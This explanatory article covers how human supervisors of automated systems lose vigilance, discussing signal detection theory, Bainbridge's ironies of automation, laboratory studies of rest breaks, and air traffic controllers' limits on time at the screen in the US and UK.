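# Keeping human supervisors of automated systems alert: breaks, rotation, training and staffing rules

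## Why people who watch automated systems miss faults

Supervisory control is work in which a machine does the task and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. That person, the operator, might be a pilot with the autopilot on, an engineer in a power station's control room, or a programmer overseeing an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files). The machine usually works, so the operator has little to do except watch for rare failures. Psychologists began to study the problem in 1943, when the British air force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators missed German submarines. Employers and regulators have since tried to address it with rest breaks, rosters, training, planted tests and second operators.

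In an invented but ordinary example, a computer in a chemical plant holds a reactor at its target temperature at 3:00 a.m. while an operator copies readings from the screens into a log every fifteen minutes. At 3:20, a cooling valve starts to stick. The computer compensates by opening a second valve wider, so the temperature stays on target, and the only sign of trouble is that the second valve gradually opens further from its starting position of 40%. The operator logs 48% at 3:30 and 61% at 3:45. No alarm sounds, because no reading has crossed a limit.

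*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short and still influential paper on process control, describes two ways people miss faults. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control, and people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Four causes, four remedies

Operators may miss a fault because they have been watching for too long, and the obvious remedy is a break. Time on task is how long a person has worked at the same monitoring job without a break. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of response, as a person keeps watching for rare signals. Performance usually drops steeply at first and then levels off; in the wartime laboratory studies, most of the loss came in the first half hour. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out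 that individuals rarely follow this group pattern closely and that some studies find no decrement.

Supervisors may also miss faults because of sleep-related fatigue, which is reduced alertness from too little sleep, long time awake or working at night. Researchers usually measure it with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a timer appears at irregular intervals and the person stops it as fast as possible. A response that takes half a second or more usually counts as a lapse. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, both partial sleep loss (around four hours) and a whole night without sleep have moderate to large effects on this test, even in a three-minute version. Time on task can have little effect in three minutes, so a coffee break probably won't make up for lost sleep. Time of day has a separate effect because alertness follows the body's daily rhythm.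 Working outside one's best hours does further harm, especially to people who are naturally late risers. Sleep loss also worsens the vigilance decrement, especially when the task is demanding, so a spell that is safe at ten in the morning may be too long at four in the morning.

Even a well-rested operator can lose focus in her first half hour of monitoring if she has too little to do. This loss of engagement is called passive fatigue, while active fatigue comes from overload. An operator with passive fatigue needs something to do, because more sleep won't help much and a shorter shift only reduces the time she spends bored.

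Finally, she may have trusted the computer too much. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant because it usually works. For example, she barely glances at the valve because the controller has worked properly for two years. Automation bias means accepting a system's output or advice over other evidence that it is wrong. In this case, she sees the valve at 61%, but a banner on the screen reads "all normal" and she believes the banner. Bainbridge argued that an operator will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. Checking a reliable machine less often is sensible up to a point, but an operator who has never seen it fail has no good way to know how much checking its actual failure rate calls for.

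### Failing to see and declining to report

A count of missed faults combines two kinds of error. The operator may have been unable to tell signs of the fault from the usual noise, or she may have half noticed the fault and decided it was not worth reporting. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, urge vigilance researchers to separate the two with signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made under uncertainty.

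In that theory, each item the operator inspects gives her some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Sound items give little on average and faulty items give more, but both vary, so the two bell curves overlap. She sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds it. Her hit rate H is the share of real faults that she reports, and her false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items that she wrongly reports. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Two measures follow:

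- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity measures how well the supervisor can distinguish a fault from normal running. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. At zero she has no bias towards or against reporting a fault, and the higher the criterion is above zero, the more reluctant she is to report one.

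Here is an invented example of one watch.

| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate F | 5% | 1% |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.326 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.93 | 2.58 |
| Criterion c | 0.18 | 1.04 |

The operator has mainly become more reluctant to report, though a supervisor who looked only at her hits would conclude that she had stopped seeing a third of what she used to see. The change in her criterion alone would have lowered hits to about 67%, whereas the change in her sensitivity alone would have lowered them only to 87% and raised false alarms to 7%.

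Rest alone may not help an operator who has become reluctant to report faults because she has learned that they are rare. She will probably still expect few faults after a short break. But rest might make her more willing to report them. Klein and Feltmate quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who suspected in 1961 that the recovery people show after a rest is itself a change of criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before reporting a signal.

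It is also not obvious that reluctance is a mistake. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best threshold, expressed as β, the ratio between the likelihood of the evidence if the item is faulty and its likelihood if the item is sound:

best β = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [value of a correct "no" + cost of a false alarm] / [value of a hit + cost of a miss]

P(faulty) is the prevalence, the share of inspected items that contain the target. For bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of β equals c times d′, so the operator in the example went from a β of 1.7 to 14.5. If one item in a hundred is faulty and all four outcomes matter equally, the best β is 99, and she should report even less often than she does at the end of her watch. If instead a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (ignoring the value of correct answers), the best β is 1, and she was slightly too strict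 from the start. Most safety-critical jobs resemble the second case, but an operator whose manager complains about every false alarm may reasonably conclude that she is in the first.

Suppose an operator is as sharp as ever but looks away for a third of the watch. Her hits fall from 90% to 60%, as before, and her false alarms fall from 5% to 3.3%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.09 and a c of 0.79, which looks like duller perception and a stricter threshold, although neither has changed while she is looking. Klein and Feltmate warn about this confusion, which matters in practice because neither better displays nor instruction on reporting is the remedy for looking away.

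Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers become less sensitive to signals during a watch or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity. In 1979 Parasuraman tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that sensitivity falls only when events come fast and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues partly contradicted that proposal. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found an average sensitivity decline of 0.71 in standardised units, across many kinds of task.

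Thomson and colleagues pointed out in 2016, however, that people in these experiments make very few false alarms. If the false-alarm rate starts at zero, it cannot fall, so people who only become stricter about what they report will appear to have lost sensitivity. Thomson's group asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for one group they included animals without four legs as lures. When scored on only the targets and lures, people grew more reluctant to respond over time but no less able to tell the two apart. Klein and Feltmate think this does not justify concluding that sensitivity never declines, and they note that Thomson's group left out large parts of the older literature. Still, newer evidence leans towards Thomson's view. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 analysis by McCarley and colleagues that found changes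 in bias, lapses and guessing, but none in sensitivity. In a control room, where events come slowly and false alarms are few, reluctance and inattention look like better first guesses for why people miss faults than failing perception.

### Why attention runs down

Psychologists have several explanations for why an operator's threshold gradually rises or her mind wanders, and the differences between them matter to anyone drawing up a schedule.

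According to the depleted-resources account, watching is hard work because repeatedly telling a faint signal from noise uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can restore them. In support of this, performance often declines faster on harder tasks. According to the underload account, by contrast, watching is so dull that people start to respond mechanically and their thoughts wander. People do report more off-task thought as a session goes on, and they often sustain their performance better on more varied or engaging tasks. Some researchers combine the two accounts, proposing that performance suffers when mental load is either too low or too high. One experiment found that performance declined markedly over time under low and high load but not in between, though Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate.

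According to the resource-control account, a person's attentional resources stay constant during a task. The mind wanders by default, so staying on task takes deliberate control, which weakens over time. The theory does little to explain why it weakens. One possible explanation comes from opportunity-cost models, in which a person continually and unconsciously compares the value of carrying on with the value of whatever else she could be doing or thinking about. If nothing happens on the screen she is watching, the alternatives eventually seem more worthwhile.

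An older idea is that people come to expect fewer signals after training. Trainees usually see many signals in a short time, because that is an efficient way to learn what they look like. Signals are rare on the job, and people gradually report fewer of them to match. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this change in expectation as a major contributor to the rising criterion.

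The table sets out what each account implies. The column on training is mostly inference.

| Explanation | A break | A change of task | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Helps, and complete rest helps most | Helps if the new task uses different mental resources | Helps if practice makes detection less effortful |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Helps if it relieves the monotony | Helps, even if the new task is harder | Does little; a habitual task may even invite drifting |
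| Weakening control of attention | Helps if the person returns with the goal renewed | Helps if the new task seems more worth doing | Should teach people to notice drifting and return to the task |
| Expectation of few faults | Does little by itself | Does little unless faults are commoner there | Should present faults at a realistic rate |

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the first two rows against each other. In the larger of their two experiments, 521 students watched for small ovals that appeared slightly further from the centre of a screen than usual. They were interrupted after about three and a half minutes, for under two minutes, and then went back to the ovals. During the interruption, some rested with a countdown on the screen, while others carried on with the ovals, looked for target letters, or did a short memory task with either letters or positions. If watching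 drains particular mental resources, students should perform best after rest, next best after the letter-memory task, then after the letter search and the position-memory task, which share some demands with the ovals, and worst after carrying on. Only two of the 120 possible rankings fit that prediction, and the results matched one for sensitivity and the other for response time. Students who rested detected the ovals better and responded faster than before the interruption, while those who carried on got worse at both.

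A simple underload theory would require staring at a countdown to be more stimulating than a memory task, which seems unlikely. But Helton and Russell concede that the five conditions may also have differed in the total work they demanded. They also measured sensitivity with an index called A′ rather than d′. Klein and Feltmate single out A′ as an index that falls artificially when a person's bias shifts, so part of what rest restored may have been the willingness to report. The whole session lasted about seven minutes, far less than a night shift.

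Other recent work suggests that motivation also matters. In their editorial, Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people miss faults because their mental resources have run out. They conclude that no single theory explains all the findings, and Broadbent had said much the same by 1971. Employers probably do best to treat each explanation as a possible cause of missed faults, and to assume that more than one may apply on any given night.

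The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where people are forced to watch something pointless. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study that gives him some support. It found that people reading mammograms, where a miss has real consequences, did not lose sensitivity over time. But they also cite studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in which detection did get worse.

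### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Unlike people in laboratory watches, the operator in the chemical plant must deal with a fault as well as notice it. Bainbridge argues that automation leaves people with exactly the tasks it prepares them for least.

The problem starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of jobs that nobody worked out how to automate, usually including checking that the machine works and taking over when it doesn't.

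Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After some years of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. She will also be taking over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. To invent a response, she needs an understanding of the process that comes from controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it, but someone whose attention had wandered before an alarm has no time to do this.

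Bainbridge concluded from early vigilance studies that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so monitoring has to be left to an alarm. Someone must still notice if the alarm fails. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The remaining job is dull but responsible, and people resent it. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

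Bainbridge's paper relies more on reasoning than on data, and "impossible" overstates the vigilance evidence, because the half-hour figure describes an average decline, not a point at which attention stops. Its core argument has still held up well. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring an automatic controller. Strauch, a former US accident investigator, judged the problems Bainbridge raised still unresolved.

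Her modest remedies were to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not feasible, to give them a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give their operators the least practice.

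### What an organisation can vary

An employer can change time on task, by adjusting the length of each spell at the screen, and what the operator does in the break afterwards. It can rarely change the operator's brain or, in the short run, the machine. Rotation means moving people between different tasks or posts at set intervals. Relief means replacing the person at a post so that it stays staffed during a break. The two are easy to confuse on a roster, but someone who rotates to a similar screen doesn't get much rest, and Helton and Russell's results suggest that the difference between changing posts and resting matters.

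Working hours and rosters affect sleep. The simplest way to control them is a fixed limit on working time. With a fatigue risk management system, an organisation goes further by continually measuring fatigue, adjusting schedules and acting on reports.

Training can preserve the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose, and it can also shape how often they expect signals to appear. According to Gawron, newly trained operators show a much larger decrement than experienced ones, and instructors can reduce it by making signals rarer during training. However, trainees who see few faults take longer to learn what a fault looks like.

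Performance checks give operators feedback that they don't get from watching a reliable machine. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, report that regular feedback lessens the decline in vigilance, by an amount that depends on the person's cognitive ability. Real faults are too rare to score someone on, however. One way to add more is to plant test items, which are known faults or targets inserted into real work to check whether the operator catches them. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it, and Gawron likens false signals to crying wolf. Their objection is strongest where the operator responds by intervening in a live process, and weaker where someone can reveal the test straight afterwards and no harm follows.

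A second operator should catch some of the faults the first one misses, if their lapses are independent. But two people on the same night shift who trust the same computer may miss the same faults. Gawron cites a 1980 study of midair collisions in which both the pilot and the air traffic controller had failed to keep watch.

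## Radar watches and the laboratory tests of rest breaks

Psychologists first tried to work out how long a watch should last. In 1943 Kenneth Craik and Norman Mackworth wrote preliminary notes for the RAF's Coastal Command on how long an operator should watch the ASV Mark III, a radar that aircraft carried to find ships and surfaced submarines. Mackworth then studied the question in the laboratory, and arguments about rest breaks still start from his 1948 paper.

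### The Clock Test

Mackworth needed a task as easy and dull as watching a radar screen. He used a 6-inch pointer that went round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, moving the same distance every second. Occasionally it moved twice that distance, and the participant had to report it. The double movement left no mark, so anyone who was looking away when it happened could not detect it afterward.

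Accounts of the signal rate differ a little. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a short retrospective on the 1948 paper, gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both would be right if all the skips came in the first 20 minutes of each half-hour. Either way, the pointer skipped about once in every 100 to 150 movements. That is rare by laboratory standards, but 24 faults an hour would be a very high rate in a control room.

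Mackworth's participants usually watched for two hours, but some watched for one hour and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Those who watched without a break missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Participants who took the break performed as well after it as they had at the start.

Later laboratories found much the same decline. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three of them, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, people caught about 85% of the signals at first and about 75% by the end. In the other two, the detection rate fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

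The full recovery after a break matters most for a roster, but alternating half-hours takes two trained people to keep one screen staffed. Mackworth compared half an hour of rest with no rest, so he did not show that the break had to be that long. The Clock Test also cannot show precisely when the decline begins, because five minutes of watching contain only two or three skips, which is too few to score anyone on.

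### Telephone calls, feedback and amphetamines

Mackworth tried other remedies. One group watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Only one call came, after an hour, and the caller encouraged them to try harder. According to Shalev, waiting for the call made people perform worse overall, but their detections rose sharply once it came. Another group had a second display with an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

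Shalev describes the telephone message as motivating. Klein and Feltmate group it with the half-hour break as a noticeable interruption, and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Their reading seems better, since the danger-zone warning also gave people a reason to try harder and it failed. But the call both interrupted and encouraged people, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. If Klein and Feltmate are right, a manager who calls the control room during a night shift may do some good whatever she says, but a poster about staying alert probably won't. The call should be unannounced, given how waiting for a call affected Mackworth's participants.

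Giving people feedback on how they were doing also reduced or removed the decline. Gawron lists feedback among the remedies that succeed in research but are difficult to use in real work. Experimenters can give it because they know when the pointer skipped, but nobody in a control room has a list of the faults that everyone missed.

In a longer report in 1950, Mackworth added that amphetamine helped people keep watch better in the short term. More recent research has looked at caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) conclude that both can substantially reduce the decline in attention but not eliminate it. They suspect that the drugs delay or slow the decline rather than raise the level of attention a person can sustain indefinitely, but they consider the data too limited to be sure.

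### How long a break should be, and what to do in it

Klein and Feltmate describe two experiments from 1958 suggesting that breaks much shorter than Mackworth's can help. McCormack had people respond to signals for 40 to 50 minutes, and they gradually slowed down. An interruption after 40 minutes made them faster again, and a longer interruption helped more. Jenkins had people watch a version of Mackworth's clock while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they caught fewer of the clock's signals and responded more slowly to the lights as the session went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes made both declines much smaller.

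Jenkins's rests of thirty seconds every five minutes add up to about six minutes an hour, compared with thirty in Mackworth's schedule. The two experiments used different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of a long rest the short ones gave. But an employer who can't afford a relief operator every half-hour might still be able to arrange thirty seconds of cover every five minutes.

It is less clear whether a break has to be restful. In 2011 Ariga and Lleras argued that brief and rare mental breaks keep people focused. They proposed that a person avoids the decline by dropping the goal of a task and then taking it up again. If so, a short diversion would be enough. Helton and Russell replied in 2012 with *Brief Mental Breaks and Content-Free Cues May Not Keep You Focused*.

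In a later experiment relevant to this disagreement, Helton and Russell had 521 students watch for ovals slightly out of place. The table shows how performance changed from just before the interruption to just after it. Their index of sensitivity, A′, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

| During the interruption of under two minutes | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
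|---|---|---|
| Rested with a countdown | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembered letters | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Searched for target letters | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembered positions | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Carried on watching ovals | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Resting raised A′ by about half a standard deviation. The students who remembered letters matter more to the argument with Ariga and Lleras. They neither clearly improved nor clearly got worse, while those who carried on with the task clearly got worse. A diversion may therefore stop the decline without restoring what a person has already lost, and its effect seems to depend on the kind of diversion.

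Helton and Russell's smaller experiment, with 266 students, is less encouraging for rotation. On A′, an imperfect index of sensitivity, students who switched to searching for letters, which is itself a watching task, lost 0.024, and those who never stopped watching ovals lost 0.025. The switch did help with speed, as the letter searchers came back 33 milliseconds slower, while those who kept watching ovals slowed by 70. Even the students who rested were 18 milliseconds slower, although their sensitivity improved. These delays are tiny, and the session lasted only a few minutes.

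The resting students' screen showed a countdown so that they knew when the break would end. Helton and Russell point out that breaks did not always help in earlier studies, and they blame some of the failures on experimenters who did not tell people how long the break would last. A person who may have to resume at any moment has to keep watching for the signal. The same would apply to an operator who spends her break within earshot of the alarm panel because nobody has taken over from her.

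Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021), in *'I need a break'*, tested whether people benefit from choosing how long to rest. One group chose the length of its break. Each member of a second group was given a break matched to one chosen in the first group, so that only choice differed between the two. A third group had no break. Detection declined in all three groups. People who had chosen their breaks made fewer false alarms than those who had not, but only because they became more reluctant to report anything. This is an improvement only where false alarms cause serious problems, and it might do harm in a job where a miss could kill someone.

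Breaks did little for people's state of mind in the same experiment. Engagement with the task fell and distress rose in every group, whether or not its members had rested. (Worry fell too, perhaps because there was so little to worry about.)

A laboratory project at Rhodes University in South Africa, *The effects of the type of rest breaks on return-to-task performance*, appears to contradict the finding that rest works best. Participants steered a tracking task by hand for 30 minutes, took a break of either 2 or 30 minutes, and steered for another 20. Those who supervised the automation during the break were more alert than those who rested passively, and the 2-minute break worked better than the 30-minute one. People also stayed more alert when they had extra memory and decision tasks to do while steering.

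The different tasks people returned to after the break mostly explain the contradiction. Helton and Russell's students went back to spotting ovals, and an oval that appeared during the break had no bearing on the next one. The Rhodes participants went back to controlling something, as a pilot does when the autopilot disconnects, and knowing what the system has been doing helps with that. Supervising also gave them a change from steering, whereas most operators need a break from supervising itself. The Rhodes results are better evidence for keeping people informed before they take control than for making them monitor through their breaks.

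An operator who returns from a proper rest needs a few minutes to catch up before she can help in an emergency. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that systems should return people to control in stages, perhaps with a summary of the situation, but they know of no such procedure validated for routine use.

### Whether the decline carries over to real work

Sceptics have long doubted that experiments like these can tell an employer much. Peter Hancock blames the decrement largely on the laboratory, and R. R. Mackie asked in 1987 whether vigilance researchers were ready to recommend countermeasures at all. Sharpe and colleagues credit Mackie with an influential argument that laboratory findings do not always apply to real operations. They also cite a 2000 study of nuclear power plants by Mumaw and colleagues as evidence that experienced operators can compensate for a decline in vigilance. These operators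 know the state of the plant and its procedures, so they have some idea of where and when to look.

Mackworth's and Jenkins's results can also support the sceptics' case. If one telephone call or half a minute's interruption restores attention, many jobs already include the remedy. Operators answer calls, talk to colleagues, fill in logs and walk over to look at gauges, so a two-hour shift in a busy control room may contain no unbroken half-hour of watching. The argument is weaker at night, when the calls stop and colleagues are sleepy too.

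The kind of signal also matters. According to Gawron, the wartime decline was greatest when signals were brief, faint, improbable and simple. A skip of Mackworth's pointer was simple and gone in a moment, whereas the evidence of a sticking valve stays on the screen and usually grows. An operator whose attention lapses for a minute can still catch the fault in the next, so a fall in detection from 85% to 75% on the clock might mean only a short delay in the plant. The clock is a better model for jobs in which each item passes only once.

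Laboratory tests, however, probably understate the effect of rare targets. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disc. People became more reluctant to report as time passed, especially when targets were rare, though they got no worse at telling the discs apart. Many operators watch for faults far rarer than 2%. If the pattern continues below that level, which we can't assume, they may become more reluctant to report than anyone in the experiment.

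Laboratory tests therefore probably exaggerate the danger for an experienced operator with varied work and signals that persist, and may understate it for someone alone with a screen where little happens. The mammogram readers who kept their sensitivity and the military monitors who lost theirs may both be typical of their jobs.

### The claim of a decline within 5 to 15 minutes

Sharpe and colleagues accept that experience, feedback and task structure affect the size of the decline, but deny that any of these removes it. They argue that attention may have biological limits, so organisations should design jobs around those limits instead of trying to train or motivate people past them. They cite evidence that performance deteriorates within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and water-safety work, which, if this is right, makes even Mackworth's half-hour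 too long.

The figure comes from *The dangers of occupational vigilance* (Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, 2026), a scoping review with the same first author. A scoping review maps the research on a subject, usually without pooling the results or grading the studies. Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer found twelve studies, or two to three for each of the five sectors, and they call the evidence narrow and heavily reliant on laboratory simulations. That is a serious problem for the argument with the sceptics. Mackie objected that laboratory results may not hold on the job. Simulations only partly answer that objection, because they reproduce a job's displays more easily than its interruptions, colleagues and consequences.

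The size of the effect is also easy to misread. Many of the studies report a partial η² (eta squared) above 0.7, and Sharpe and colleagues take this to mean that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance. The formula is:

partial η² = variation due to time / (variation due to time + unexplained variation)

When researchers test the same people repeatedly, as they usually do to measure a decline, partial η² leaves out the stable differences between those people. Suppose that total variation in scores is 100 units, of which 80 come from some people being better than others, 14 from time on task and 6 from everything else. Partial η² is then 14 / (14 + 6), or 0.7, although time on task accounts for only 14% of the variation. A high value shows that people declined consistently, but the decline may still be small. In Helton and Russell's larger experiment, students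 slowed from 505 to 554 milliseconds before the interruption. That difference of about a twentieth of a second would not matter to the operator of a chemical plant, yet its partial η² was 0.41.

Several of the examples that Sharpe and colleagues add concern problems other than time on task. They cite radiologists who read more slowly and less accurately after overnight shifts, and sailors who had more lapses over several days if they slept badly. Both are mainly evidence about sleep, and a 15-minute limit on watching a screen would do little for either group. They also report that accidents are twice as severe in jobs that demand high vigilance, but organisations tend to demand vigilance where accidents would be severe anyway, so that comparison is weak evidence about attention. For nuclear operators, they cite a 1995 paper on mode errors, in which people lose track of what the automation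 is set to do, a mistake an operator can make in the first minute of a shift.

The lifeguard studies are more relevant. Lifeguards may watch the water for up to an hour without a break, and a 2023 experiment by Sharpe and others compared how well experts and novices do this. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker report declines as early as five minutes into the task. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers affected the size of the decline but never eliminated it. *Human attention has natural limits*, a University of Chichester news item about the same line of research, reports a decline after 10 to 30 minutes and adds that experienced lifeguards still outperformed novices. Both figures are well under an hour, which is a reasonable argument for shorter turns at the pool. The argument is weaker for people who supervise machines, because a lifeguard has to search a changing crowd and a supervisor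 may have almost nothing to search.

A decline after five minutes may also differ from a decline after half an hour. Shalev notes that researchers now produce declines within minutes by making the task harder or by testing people who struggle to sustain attention, and he leaves open whether these share a cause with the slow decline that comes from long, boring work. If the causes differ, a two-minute rest that reverses one decline may do little for the other. This affects much of the evidence on breaks, because many studies use short sessions, which are far cheaper to run. Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*, a current computer version, takes an hour or more in full, but its short form lasts about 20 minutes and so ends before Mackworth's first break began. Helton and Russell's students finished within about seven minutes.

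Sharpe and colleagues support the idea of a biological ceiling with two pieces of evidence: experienced meditators, who train their attention for years, still decline on objective tests, and in a study of 10,000 people even the best performers got worse over time. Both findings suggest that practice won't make anyone immune. Neither shows how long a well-rested operator can safely watch a particular screen, and Sharpe and colleagues concede that the evidence does not establish a hard limit. They argue for acting anyway because employers are already designing monitoring jobs on assumptions about attention that have even less support. They expect the problem to grow as AI tools take over the first reading of scans or the first search for anomalies, because people will be left watching a system that rarely errs. In a team, each member may also assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a mistake.

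Sharpe and colleagues want trials that compare rotation, and automation that adapts to the operator's state, with attempts to improve attention directly. They also want long-term studies of errors in monitoring jobs, which could give a limit on continuous watching a firmer basis. They do not propose a specific limit, and they say no agreed one exists because regulators and professional bodies have not systematically built vigilance research into their scheduling guidance. Some industries, including air traffic control, do restrict time at the screen, but they say these schedules are based more on operational convenience and training doctrine than on research on attention.

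## Air traffic controllers: limits on time at the screen, relief and rosters

Air traffic control already limits how long people watch a screen, usually to about two hours. Controllers only partly supervise automation. Software predicts where aircraft will go and warns of some conflicts, but controllers still direct the traffic themselves, so for most of the day they have far more to do than the operator in the chemical plant. At night, when few aircraft fly, their work is more like the operator's.

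### A controller's shift

A controller works at a position, a workstation for controlling a block of airspace or part of an airport. In heavy traffic, two or three people may share a position, with one talking to pilots while another plans ahead. In light traffic, supervisors combine positions so that one controller covers a larger area. This description comes from *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, a 2024 report by the sleep and fatigue specialists Mark Rosekind, Erin Flynn-Evans and Charles Czeisler for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs most US air traffic control.

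Controllers call time on task "time on position", and it ends when a colleague relieves them. Under the FAA's procedures, the incoming controller first watches the position. The outgoing controller then gives a spoken briefing from a checklist that covers items such as the weather, equipment faults and the aircraft under control. The two make clear when responsibility passes, and the outgoing controller stays long enough to check that nothing was left out.

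Local managers and union representatives negotiate controllers' rosters every year, according to the government audit *FAA Air Traffic Controller Scheduling Practices* (2013). The FAA panel was told that each of the 313 facilities may use 40 to 60 variants. In March 2024 supervisors were still drawing up rosters by hand, although the FAA had bought scheduling software for $17 million in 2010. The FAA also kept no central record of planned rosters, so it could not easily tell which facilities were planning tiring ones.

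### Limits in the United States and the United Kingdom

The American two-hour limit comes from a contract between the FAA and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). Under Article 33 (NATCA, 2016), employees "should not be required to spend more than two (2) consecutive hours" on operational duties without a break. The limit is phrased as a "should", and supervisors can recall controllers from their breaks. If controllers at a facility routinely exceed two hours, a union official and an FAA director must meet to plan a remedy. A controller who gets no 30-minute meal break in the middle of a shift receives 15 minutes' pay, which is unlikely to deter a short-staffed manager from withholding the break.

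Neither the contract nor the FAA's standing order on running its facilities sets a general length for breaks. The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* requires supervisors only to ensure that breaks are "of a reasonable duration". The order does set specific limits on shifts. Controllers may do no more than 10 hours of operational work in a shift, may not work more than six shifts without a regular day off, and must have at least 30 consecutive hours off in every seven days.

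Britain used to have a national scheme limiting controllers' hours. In 1990 a minister told Parliament that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) would introduce the limits in October 1991, allowing a year for control units to recruit enough staff first (Hansard, 1990). A later CAA policy document records that the scheme, known as SRATCOH, began in 1992. Evidence of its limits on screen time comes from an online discussion between S76Heavy, Guy D'ageradar and Roger That (2002), all pseudonyms, in which one participant gives the British rule as at most two hours in the seat and then at least 30 minutes off. Civil Air, the Australian controllers' union, has published the text of a scheme with the same limit, under which controllers could split the 30 minutes into several breaks.

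In March 2022 the CAA deleted the scheme from its requirements for air traffic services. Providers now have to develop, implement and monitor their own rostering systems, using scientific principles, their own data and best practice, according to the CAA's *Fatigue in air traffic management*. Under the regulation, ATS.OR.320, each provider sets its own limits, such as the longest time without a break and the minimum rest between shifts.

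| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The FAA, partly by agreement with the union | Each provider, under a legal duty to have a rostering system |
| Continuous time at the screen | "Should not" exceed two hours | The provider's limit |
| Length of breaks | "Reasonable"; longer at night if staffing allows | The provider's ratio of duty to breaks |
| Rest between shifts in 2026 | 10 hours, or 12 after a midnight shift | The provider's minimum |
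| Night work | At least two certified controllers, unless none are available | The provider's limit on consecutive nights |

A British provider can therefore be stricter than the old national rule. In *A Question of SCRATCOH*, another anonymous online discussion, a controller at the Swanwick centre describes a local agreement that limits daytime sessions at the screen to 90 minutes, followed by a half-hour break. American controllers who reach 10 operational hours may carry on with non-operational tasks, whereas the British CAA counts such tasks as duty. The British approach makes more sense for sleep-related fatigue, because paperwork keeps a person awake for just as long as radar work does.

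### Fresh controllers and extra handovers

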